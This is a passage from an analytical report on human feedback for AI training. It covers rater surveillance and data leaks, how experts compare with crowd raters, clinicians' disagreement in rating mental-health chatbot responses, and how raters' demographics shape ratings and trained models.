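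Some of the alleged tracking has little to do with checking raters. noyb says the tools sent information to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, whose owner, Meta, also owns 49% of Scale AI. Face scans might stop someone from renting out an account, but telling an advertising network which page a rater is viewing doesn't improve the ratings. The problem extends beyond AI training. Researchers at Northeastern University and other institutions examined nine workplace monitoring products, including Hubstaff, and found that they shared workers' data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

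Data that a company collects for good reasons can still leak. *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes at least seven class actions against Mercor after a breach at a third party. The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. People cannot change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. The recordings would also help anyone trying to impersonate a rater, so a system meant to prevent identity fraud could make it easier.

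False alarms are another problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts are false, and a screening system catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 false accounts and 198 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a face scan wrongly rejects an honest person once in 100 attempts, someone who takes it 50 times has about a 40% chance of being rejected at least once.

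A wrongly flagged rater needs a way to appeal. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one Outlier worker describes earning $20 to $30, then receiving an email that said the account was suspended for breaking company policy. The worker asked about it, got no proper response, and was never paid. This is only the worker's version, and the suspension may have been justified. But the company saves money whenever it suspends someone without paying, so it has little financial incentive to look for its mistakes. A human review, a stated reason and payment for work already accepted would protect honest raters without making fraud much easier.

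Raters who deliberately misreport their judgments to push a model in a particular direction are a separate problem, because they can do it carefully, consistently and under their own names.

Getting to know a smaller group of raters probably does more to prevent ordinary cheating than adding surveillance. A company that keeps raters for months can compare their work over time and ask them to explain surprising choices. It can also pay them enough that keeping their place is worth more than renting out their account. This would be slower and more expensive than recruiting thousands of strangers for a week. But heavy surveillance may drive away some of the specialists companies most want, since a practicing lawyer or doctor usually can't let a data company take screenshots of a computer that holds clients' or patients' files.

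## Do domain experts give better feedback than ordinary raters?

Laboratories pay practicing lawyers and doctors many times what they pay crowd raters because they expect better judgments. Recent evidence supports this expectation only in part. Experts are valuable when an answer contains a mistake that only someone with training would notice, but they often disagree badly with one another about what a good answer looks like. The usual view is more favorable to experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, calls them "non-negotiable" for safety-critical work such as evaluating medical advice, and describes their consistency as high and that of crowd raters as variable.

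### Telling a right answer from a plausible one

A crowd rater who reads two answers to a chemistry question can tell which is clearer and better organized, but may not know which describes the right reaction. If the wrong answer is more fluent, the rater will probably choose it, and the reward model will learn to give fluent mistakes higher scores. This happened on a small scale at Anthropic in 2022, when raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

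The classic evidence comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023. Experts in several fields wrote the questions and tried to answer one another's. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* reports that this showed the chemistry questions were very hard for physicists. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled non-experts who could search the web scored 34%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

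Raters usually judge answers instead of producing them, and judging is easier. But someone who scores 34% after searching the web has little basis for choosing between two conflicting answers. Experts' judgments can also be wrong. They missed about a third of the questions, though some of the questions may have been flawed.

Models have since scored as high as 95% on the benchmark's hardest 198 questions, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, and by September 2026 Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. That score isn't directly comparable with the experts' 65%, because the experts who checked these 198 questions answered them all correctly, while at most one in three non-experts answered each one correctly.

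Still, an expert's disagreement with a model is weaker evidence that the model is wrong than it used to be. If a model is right on 95% of questions and an expert on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, then when only one of them is right, it will be the model 83% of the time. A laboratory that always sided with the expert would train its model on the wrong answer in most of those cases.

Experts can catch flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) collected step-by-step solutions that AI models had written to mathematics problems and to college exam questions in 30 subjects. Three subject experts, paid $250 an hour, checked each solution that ended in the correct answer. They rejected about 40% of these solutions for flawed reasoning, whereas a computer that compared only the final answers would have accepted them all.

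The models were from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. The result is good evidence that experts catch errors an automatic check would miss. But because Yasunaga and colleagues didn't show the same solutions to crowd raters, it doesn't show how many of those errors an attentive person without the training would have caught.

For many tasks, crowd raters may no longer be able to improve a model much. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites research in which reward models already outperformed non-expert raters, so that only the best human judgments could improve them further. It also cites a finding that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. If so, fewer people can usefully correct a model as it improves.

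Experts make mistakes even when they have plenty of time. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by specialists. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. Anyone grading with the original problems would have marked some correct AI answers as wrong.

### When experts and crowd raters judge the same answers

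Most of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. Researchers can use MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, to compare experts and crowd raters on ordinary preference comparisons. Two crowd raters and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used these judgments to find out how much it matters which group a laboratory treats as correct. The two experts who judged the same pair of answers disagreed 50.1% of the time. When two raters split, there is no majority, so the results depend on how the analyst breaks ties. Depending on the rule used, experts and crowd raters picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items.

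Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too. The groups disagreed on 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Across the whole dataset, the groups disagreed about as often when one model was clearly better as when the two were close.

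Experts and crowd raters disagreed on individual items but ranked the six models in the same order. Many of the disagreements cancel out, because the expert may prefer model A on one disputed item and model B on the next. Switching from experts to crowd raters therefore changed each model's win rate (the share of comparisons it wins) only slightly, by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

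Two neighboring models swap ranks only if the lower one gains enough on the higher one to close the gap. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Models 4 points apart therefore have about a 6% chance of swapping, and models 2.2 points apart have about a 20% chance.

A longer ranking fits more models into the same range, so the gaps shrink and more pairs could swap. Ten evenly spaced models form nine neighboring pairs, each with a 20% chance of swapping, so the chance that at least one model moves is about 86%.

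| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | Over 99.9% |

The six real models were unevenly spaced, with one gap of 11.1 points and another of only 0.8. The pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places. The unchanged order was the most likely result, but it also involved some luck. The estimates for longer rankings assume that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, and six models are too few to test those assumptions well.

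It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from expertise. Suppose experts and crowd raters don't differ, and on each item every rater picks the most popular of three verdicts (A, B or a tie) two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. Any two raters would then agree on half the items, as MultiPref's experts did. If we took two pairs of these raters and kept only the items on which the members of each pair agreed with each other, the two pairs would still give different verdicts about 20% of the time. If the most popular verdict were never a tie, they would name opposite winners about 10% of the time.

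Those figures are close to Jha's 23.6% and 9.2%. The comparison is rough, because real items vary in difficulty and raters are more likely to be unanimous on easy ones, which would lower the expected disagreement. The groups probably do differ somewhat, since each model appeared in roughly 3,500 comparisons, and over that many, random disagreement would typically shift a win rate by about one point, not 1.9. But most of the item-by-item disagreement could be the same as among any four people comparing chatbot answers.

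A second dataset, MT-Bench, fits this reading. It includes judgments by its creators and by experts they recruited. On 246 sets of judgments where each group was unanimous within itself, the two groups gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were arguably experts, yet they differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowd raters.

Jha describes MultiPref's experts only as "screened domain experts", without explaining what they had to know or prove. Jha also quotes the MultiPref paper's phrase "normal and expert crowdworker annotations", so the experts may have been crowd workers with an extra qualification. A company that hires practicing specialists might see a larger difference between experts and ordinary raters. MultiPref also has no independent set of correct answers, so even a large difference wouldn't show which group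 was right.

An AI judge's score also depends on which group it is compared with. Jha had three open models judge a sample of the same comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On items where the two human groups differed, the model that most favored the crowd's choices agreed with the crowd 46% of the time and with the experts 34%. This is possibly because the models were trained on crowd raters' preferences, but Jha couldn't test this.

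The judges were also rather unreliable. The one that leaned most toward the crowd reversed its choice on 45% of items when the two answers swapped places, and the steadier judges leaned less. Even so, a laboratory that validates an AI judge against crowd raters could report an agreement figure several points higher than it would get with experts, so readers need to know which group it used.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

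Mental health is a harder test, because a bad answer can do serious harm and few people would want untrained raters to make the final judgment. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages from users in distress. The psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential harm, empathy and how clearly it stated the limits of AI. They had detailed descriptions of every score and a 90-minute training session in which they practiced on examples and discussed their differences.

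The three psychiatrists still agreed very little. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging their scores raised the figures to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The psychiatrists agreed least in their scores for stating the limits of AI. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4.

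Both positions are reasonable, because a repeated reminder may protect an isolated user who has begun to treat a chatbot as a doctor, or it may make someone in distress close the chat. The interviews suggested that the psychiatrists also differed in what they cared about overall. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the response would encourage the person to seek help, and the third paid most attention to cultural context. One of them said there is no objective test for a good response.

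Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, but their figures show very slightly more on responses that might reinforce hallucinations. Scores deviated by an average of 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for responses to people with ADHD. Disagreement was greatest in some of the most dangerous cases, though the differences between categories were modest.

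These deviations also make the psychiatrists look less divided than the intraclass correlations do. Most scores were near the upper end of the scale, and the correlation tends to be low when most responses deserve about the same score, such as a 4. It also falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another, even if both rank the responses in the same order. Adjusting for strictness wouldn't help much with the scores on the limits of AI, though, because a rater who gives almost every response a 2 provides very little information about which is better.

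Jafari and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a clash between coherent clinical philosophies. The interviews support this, but they took place after the rating, and people may give tidier reasons for their scores afterward than they had at the time. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales. It defines 5 as the best score on every scale, but treats one psychiatrist's harm scores, which averaged above 4.7, as a sign of strictness. If 5 meant least harmful, this psychiatrist was the most lenient of the three about harm and the strictest about disclaimers, a less unified outlook than the paper describes.

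Jafari and colleagues also chose the three experts for their different specialties and approaches, so they were more likely to disagree than three colleagues from one clinic. The researchers present the study as proof that such disagreement can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. That seems right, and it is enough to show that certified specialists don't automatically give consistent ratings.

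### Why other clinicians agreed

Clinicians agreed much more closely in a study of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six licensed clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the psychiatrists across all eight qualities.

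Both studies had three raters per item, so the number of raters doesn't explain this. The scoring was very different. VERA-MH's clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about safety when it needed to. For each of five aspects of safety, their answers determined whether the rating was best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The worst problem decided the rating, so the clinicians didn't have to weigh a warm tone against a missing crisis number.

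The VERA-MH form also set standards that the psychiatrists had to set for themselves. Under its rules, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI can't receive the top category for respecting its limits, but the omission alone is rated unlikely to cause harm. That rule would have largely resolved the psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers without either of them having to change their mind.

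Other conditions made agreement more likely. The conversations varied widely in quality, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful, and raters agree more easily about responses that are clearly good or clearly bad. The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians feedback. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, so they may have shared habits and training that outside clinicians would not have.

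Even with these advantages, the clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply, which the 0.77 alone does not show. In 63 of the 229 cases where two clinicians differed, one called the chatbot's behavior best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm.

Raters may not need to be clinicians to apply rules that clinicians helped write. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) developed seven yes-or-no questions with psychologists and psychiatrists for judging responses to people with psychosis. One asks whether the response validates the user's delusion. The researchers tried the questions on three practice cases and rewrote those that raters had interpreted differently. Two people then judged 64 responses and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. The paper doesn't describe these two as clinicians, and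 much of the clinical judgment was already in the questions. Under one question, for example, any challenge to a user's delusion counts as a fault, so a rater doesn't have to decide whether the challenge is good therapy.

Reese and colleagues think yes-or-no questions helped. In an earlier study, they note, a 10-point scale and broad criteria produced very little agreement between AI judges and people. But yes-or-no questions aren't enough to ensure agreement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark for medical conversations, physicians decided whether a response met a written criterion and still disagreed fairly often.

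*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two physicians would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. That implies a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only about 0.37. OpenAI used a different method and measured agreement among physicians at 55% to 75%. Its AI grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

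| Study | Who judged each item | What they decided | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Scores from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | 0.15 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Usually two physicians | Whether a response met a criterion | About 0.37 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Three clinicians from one company | One of four categories, using a 30-item form | 0.77 |
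| Reese and colleagues | Two raters | Yes or no to seven questions | 0.80 |

The studies used different statistics and material, so small differences between these numbers mean little. But the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to dismiss. Both of the more successful studies used specific questions that the researchers had tried out with raters.

HealthBench also suggests that experts disagree partly because the conversations they judge are unclear. Physicians split on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked important information or was ambiguously worded, but on only about 13% when nothing was unclear. They also split on only 13% when the medicine itself was uncertain. Physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer and that a good response should say so. But if a patient's age or medication is missing, each physician may assume different details.

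This explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Individual physicians' strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing the harshest and most lenient physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Physicians who seemed to be judging cases in their own specialty disagreed as much as the others, but the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each physician had judged, and they could have missed a real effect.

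Most of the disagreement was specific to the combination of response and criterion. Some of it may come from physicians who would change their own answer on another day, but this can't be checked because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time when they re-examined slides showing atypia, a borderline abnormality. A laboratory could have its experts judge a few cases twice to learn whether they hold firm but different views or are unsure.

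### Better raters or better-equipped raters

A laboratory can give its existing raters more help instead of hiring better-qualified people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of working with the same group of raters, who checked preference comparisons used to train a reward model. The model's average score on several benchmarks started at 71.0.

In the first version, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, and the score rose by 0.4 points. In the second, they also saw AI-written notes on each comparison, including the kind of task, what users would want from a good answer and how to judge it, and the score rose by 1.1 points. In the third, raters followed a full set of rules and could use search engines and AI assistants. They had to look up factual claims and have an AI run any code, but they made the final decision. The score rose by 3.2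 points, eight times the gain from unaided judgment.

Each version used a different set of comparisons so that raters couldn't remember their earlier answers. Before the raters checked the three sets, models trained on them scored within 0.6 points of one another. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is much too large to come from differences between the sets. The raters' judgment also seems to have mattered, since in a separate test, AI models checking the data without human raters improved the score by only 0.1 points. That test used 2025 models, and current ones might do better.

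The experiment didn't include a group of credentialed experts without tools, so it can't show whether tools matter more than expertise. GPQA suggests that this depends on the question. Non-experts with web search scored only nine points above guessing, because the questions were designed so that finding the right page wasn't enough. Tools work well for checking a date, a quotation or whether a program runs. They work much less well when the rater must understand several pages of physics before knowing what to look for.

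AI assistants may make expertise more useful in technical subjects. A rater with no scientific training could now get most GPQA questions right by copying a leading model's answers, but the rater would contribute nothing. An expert can at least recognize some of the model's errors.

Experts benefit from better instructions too. In pilot studies, some of the $250-an-hour experts working for Yasunaga and colleagues objected to trivial or unanswerable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. At very little cost, the researchers rewrote the instructions to tell experts to look for major errors and important omissions, and to explain what those were. The share of correctness judgments on which all three raters agreed rose from 61% to 75%. For yes-or-no judgments, that means agreement between any two raters rose from about 74% to about 83%.

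### What a credential buys

Domain experts are most likely to give more accurate feedback than ordinary raters when a judgment can be shown to be wrong. A pharmacist can notice a dangerous dose, a mathematician a false step in a proof, and a lawyer a repealed statute. Experts are most worth paying for when the mistake is hard to look up and the answer would persuade a non-expert. A laboratory should still test each expert on problems whose answers several people have verified, because someone with a degree may not be better than the model.

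For everyday requests, such as a birthday message or a summary of a meeting, the evidence for paying experts is weak. *Whose Gold?* found that experts often disagree with each other, and that much of their disagreement with crowd raters could arise even if the experts' training had no effect. Explaining the task well and giving raters time to check facts will probably improve these comparisons more than hiring experts would.

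In areas such as mental health, a specialist's feedback often reflects one professional school of thought. It can still be valuable, because a psychiatrist who has treated hundreds of suicidal patients knows things about them that a crowd rater doesn't, even if an equally experienced colleague would handle the same conversation differently. But a laboratory can't describe that feedback as what psychiatrists in general think. It needs to ask specialists from several schools, find out where they differ, and decide openly which approach its chatbot will follow.

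This makes the people who write the criteria especially important. Writing criteria may also be the best use of scarce expert time, because trained raters or AI judges can apply many of them once they are specific. VERA-MH's AI judges agreed with the clinicians' majority about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But depending on the model, they missed 15% to 23% of the ratings clinicians had marked as potentially very harmful. That is too many to leave unchecked for a chatbot that talks to suicidal users, so clinicians would still have to review a sample of the conversations the AI judges had passed as safe.

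## Does it matter which social groups the raters come from?

Specialists may disagree because they trained in different schools, and raters of any kind may disagree because they differ in age, politics, race or nationality. If a laboratory recruits mostly from one group, its model could pick up that group's tastes. Groups differ on average in how they rate some things, especially hateful and offensive language. But ratings vary far more within each group than between groups, and when researchers trained models on ratings from contrasting groups, the models' behavior shifted by only a few points out of 100.

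### Who is in the pool

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of the roughly 40 replied. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. OpenAI described the contractors as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but the respondents' nationalities were a little more varied, with about 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American and the rest from seven other countries. These figures are rough, since about half the team didn't answer. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that researchers could communicate easily with everyone, and acknowledged that it didn't represent all the people the models would affect.

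Larger pools are skewed too. Eckman and colleagues cite research from 2012 which found that Mechanical Turk's workers were younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and aimed for a balance of ages and political views. Even so, 73% were 40 or younger and only 4% were over 60. About 54% placed themselves on the liberal side and 19% on the conservative side.

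Because the main developers disclose so little, outsiders can't tell whether the pools behind current models look like this.

A skewed pool of raters produces skewed ratings only if the same trait affects both who signs up and how they judge. Eckman and colleagues illustrate this with a survey about health insurance. If researchers hand out the questionnaire in doctors' waiting rooms, they will overestimate how many people are insured, because insurance affects both who is in the room and what they answer. A pool of young programmers would not distort ratings of whether a piece of code runs, because age doesn't affect that judgment.

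However, it is not always obvious which questions raters will answer the same way regardless of background. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which raters in the United States were more likely than raters in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image.

### How groups differ on hate speech

Researchers have begun to collect ratings in ways that show differences between groups. Ali and colleagues point to DICES, a 2023 dataset for evaluating chatbot safety that treats disagreement among raters as useful information. PRISM, released in 2024, includes raters' answers to a survey about themselves. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) write in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that public preference datasets rarely include such detailed personal information.

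Some of the clearest evidence of group differences comes from older research on hate speech. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 50,000 social media comments rated by 10,000 people. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as how disrespectful or violent it was.

A rater who gives high scores may be easily offended or may simply have seen worse comments. To separate the two, Sachdeva and colleagues used item response theory, a method often applied to exams, where a low mark can come from a weak student, a hard question or a strict examiner. In simplified terms, their model was:

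log-odds of giving the next higher rating = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − reluctance of the rater − rarity of the higher rating

A question is difficult if only very hateful comments get high ratings on it, as with the question about genocide. The researchers estimated each rater's reluctance twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. The difference between the two estimates shows which kind of comment the rater judged more harshly.

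For the typical Black rater, the odds of a higher rating were 1.42 times as great when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. That would raise a 50% chance to 59%. For the typical white rater, the figure was 0.97, almost no difference.

Raters' sensitivity to comments about Black people also varied with their politics, gender and religion. Liberals were more sensitive than conservatives, women more than men, and non-religious people more than Christians. Income and education made no significant difference. Black raters were only slightly more likely than others to be liberal, female or non-religious, so race can't account for most of these gaps.

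Individual raters varied widely, though, and most showed no significant lean in either direction when Sachdeva and colleagues tested them one at a time. This is partly because the 4,276 raters in this analysis had judged only about six relevant comments each, too few to reveal a modest lean.

The evidence on gender is mixed. Sachdeva and colleagues cite a study in which women were more likely than men to label political and personal content about women as hate speech. But *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* cites another in which 40 men and 40 women judged 400 German statements about women consistently, especially the most extreme ones.

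Pei and Jurgens also found that women and men rated online comments as almost equally offensive. Black raters gave scores about 0.29 points higher than white raters did, and people aged 25 to 39 gave lower scores than the youngest adults. The regression adjusted for the comment being rated but apparently not for each of the 262 raters supplying about 50 scores. A few unusually strict or lenient raters in a small group could therefore make the whole group seem different.

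Attitudes may matter more directly than demographic categories. Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets directed at women and fill in questionnaires about themselves. Workers' politics, personality, moral outlook and sexist attitudes affected how many tweets they flagged and how often they agreed with the researchers' labels. A laboratory could balance its pool by sex and age and still recruit mostly people with similar attitudes.

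### How groups differ in ordinary conversations

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ranked 28 models, overall and within each social group, by asking 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to talk to two anonymous models at once and say which was better.

Age made the biggest difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people.

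Part of this movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should shift the political and ethnic rankings about as much, so it probably doesn't explain why age stands out. Differences in topic might explain it. Participants could talk about anything they liked, and if younger people asked for help with code while older people asked about their health, the rankings could differ even if everyone had the same taste in answers.

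The three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and benefits from the conclusion that such samples are necessary, but they have released the data for others to check. If the age difference is real, it raises a concern about using a pool as young as OpenAI's was in 2022.

The study by Petrova and colleagues can't settle whether groups disagree about safety. Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Ordinary conversations apparently give people little reason to prefer one model to another on trust, ethics and safety.

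### Why a person's group predicts so little

Other researchers have tried to predict individual ratings from people's backgrounds, with much less success. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes a 2023 analysis of eight datasets, in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study of raters in 50 countries that found significant differences between countries, but larger ones between individuals.

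*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. It reports that adding components for raters' social groups to a model that predicts how each rater will label a text did not significantly improve the model. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also found no relevant link between raters' backgrounds and their labels.

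Other evidence suggests that raters' social groups do matter. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), demographic information reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 10%. But the same paper cites figures from jury learning, the 2022 method that models each rater separately, which suggest that demographics capture only part of how raters differ. When the jury learning model was given only the text and the rater's demographic details, its predictions were off by 0.81 points on average. When it was also given the rater's identity, the error fell to 0.61.

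Some of the apparent benefit of demographic information may come from identifying individual raters. In a small pool, only one rater may be a 58-year-old Filipino woman with a master's degree, so a model given all those details can learn her personal habits, which then look like traits of her group. *Beyond Demographics* points out that some studies reporting gains from demographics never checked whether the rater's ID alone would have worked as well.

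These findings are consistent with the group differences in hate speech ratings. Suppose two groups' average ratings differ by 0.3 points, about the gap Pei and Jurgens found between Black and white raters, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. Group membership would then explain only about 2% of the variation in ratings. If we picked one person from each group, the one from the group with the higher average would give the higher rating only 58% of the time.

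However, a model learns from thousands of ratings, so differences between individual raters largely cancel out, but a tendency shared by the whole pool does not. If a laboratory replaced one of these groups with the other, its average rating would shift by the full 0.3 points. Group averages can therefore matter for training even though they barely help predict an individual rater's scores.

Recruiting by group is an inefficient way to find different opinions, because two people from the same group usually differ almost as much as two people from different groups.

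### Do the differences reach the model?

Earlier studies of software that detects abusive language gave some reason to think that raters' social groups matter. Eckman and colleagues cite two in which models trained on different groups' labels made different predictions. Sachdeva and colleagues note that in one of these studies, the raters' age, education and native language made a difference, but their gender did not.

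Ali and colleagues ran a much fuller test with language models. Each of their 1,095 participants rated five answers on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety filtering and sometimes told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. They excluded about a quarter of the people they had recruited, who had failed attention checks, rushed or given uniform answers.

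The next table lists the group differences that were statistically significant. Ali and colleagues say that men rated answers "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a difference in odds, which makes the gap sound larger than it is. The last column shows what each difference would mean if half the comparison group agreed with a statement such as "this answer is toxic".

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in odds | Agreement if the comparison group is at 50% |
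|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men with women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black with white participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Black with white participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 with ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

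The researchers ran 70 such tests, so some of these results could be due to chance. But all seven had a p-value of 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in 70 tests on average. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

People within each group still disagreed a great deal about toxicity, so no group had a common view for a model to learn. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.38 for men and for women, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.44 for Black participants and 0.35 for white participants.

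Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train seven open models on different groups' ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

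The effects stayed within the quality the raters had judged. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

The last two results are surprising because conservative and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness. One explanation is that more generous raters approve of weaker answers, so training on their ratings improves the model less. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also reflect a standard closer to that of liberal or white raters. Ali and colleagues compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, which doesn't rule out such a bias. They didn't ask Black participants which of the trained models they preferred, so the lower score doesn't show that the model trained on Black participants' ratings would serve them worse.

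Using seven models also makes the experiment's evidence about the groups look stronger than it is. All seven learned from the same people, only 138 of whom were Black, and a different 138 Black participants might have produced a different result. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Two of the seven initially scored about as well as random guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Questions about gender are more likely than most to divide men from women and liberals from conservatives, so the effect on a typical mix of prompts would probably be smaller.

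### The larger effect of combining the ratings

In the same study, the way the researchers processed the ratings often mattered more than whose ratings they were. About three people had judged each answer, and they gave different scores on about 85% of them. Ali and colleagues therefore tried five ways of handling disagreement and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models:

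| How they handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Pick one rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote did. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Keeping all five points on the rating scale reduced toxicity by 0.044 more than converting each rating to agree or disagree did, which is also a slightly larger effect than that of the raters' gender.

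Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries important information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Their results support a narrower conclusion because the training sets differed in size. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, while averaging or voting left one for each of 1,761 answers. Requiring unanimity left only about 260 answers, so its poor result may be mostly due to a lack of data.

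The fairest comparison is between averaging and majority voting, because both used the same answers. Averaging did clearly better, even though it also gives the model a single number and hides the disagreement. This is probably because voting works badly with three people and a five-point scale. If the raters choose 1, 3 and 5, no score has a majority, and the study's rule picks one at random, whereas an average of 3 uses all three answers. This would also explain why voting did hardly better than taking one rater's answer. For a laboratory with only a few ratings per item, averaging is a simple improvement whatever its raters' backgrounds.

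### What InstructGPT's held-out raters showed

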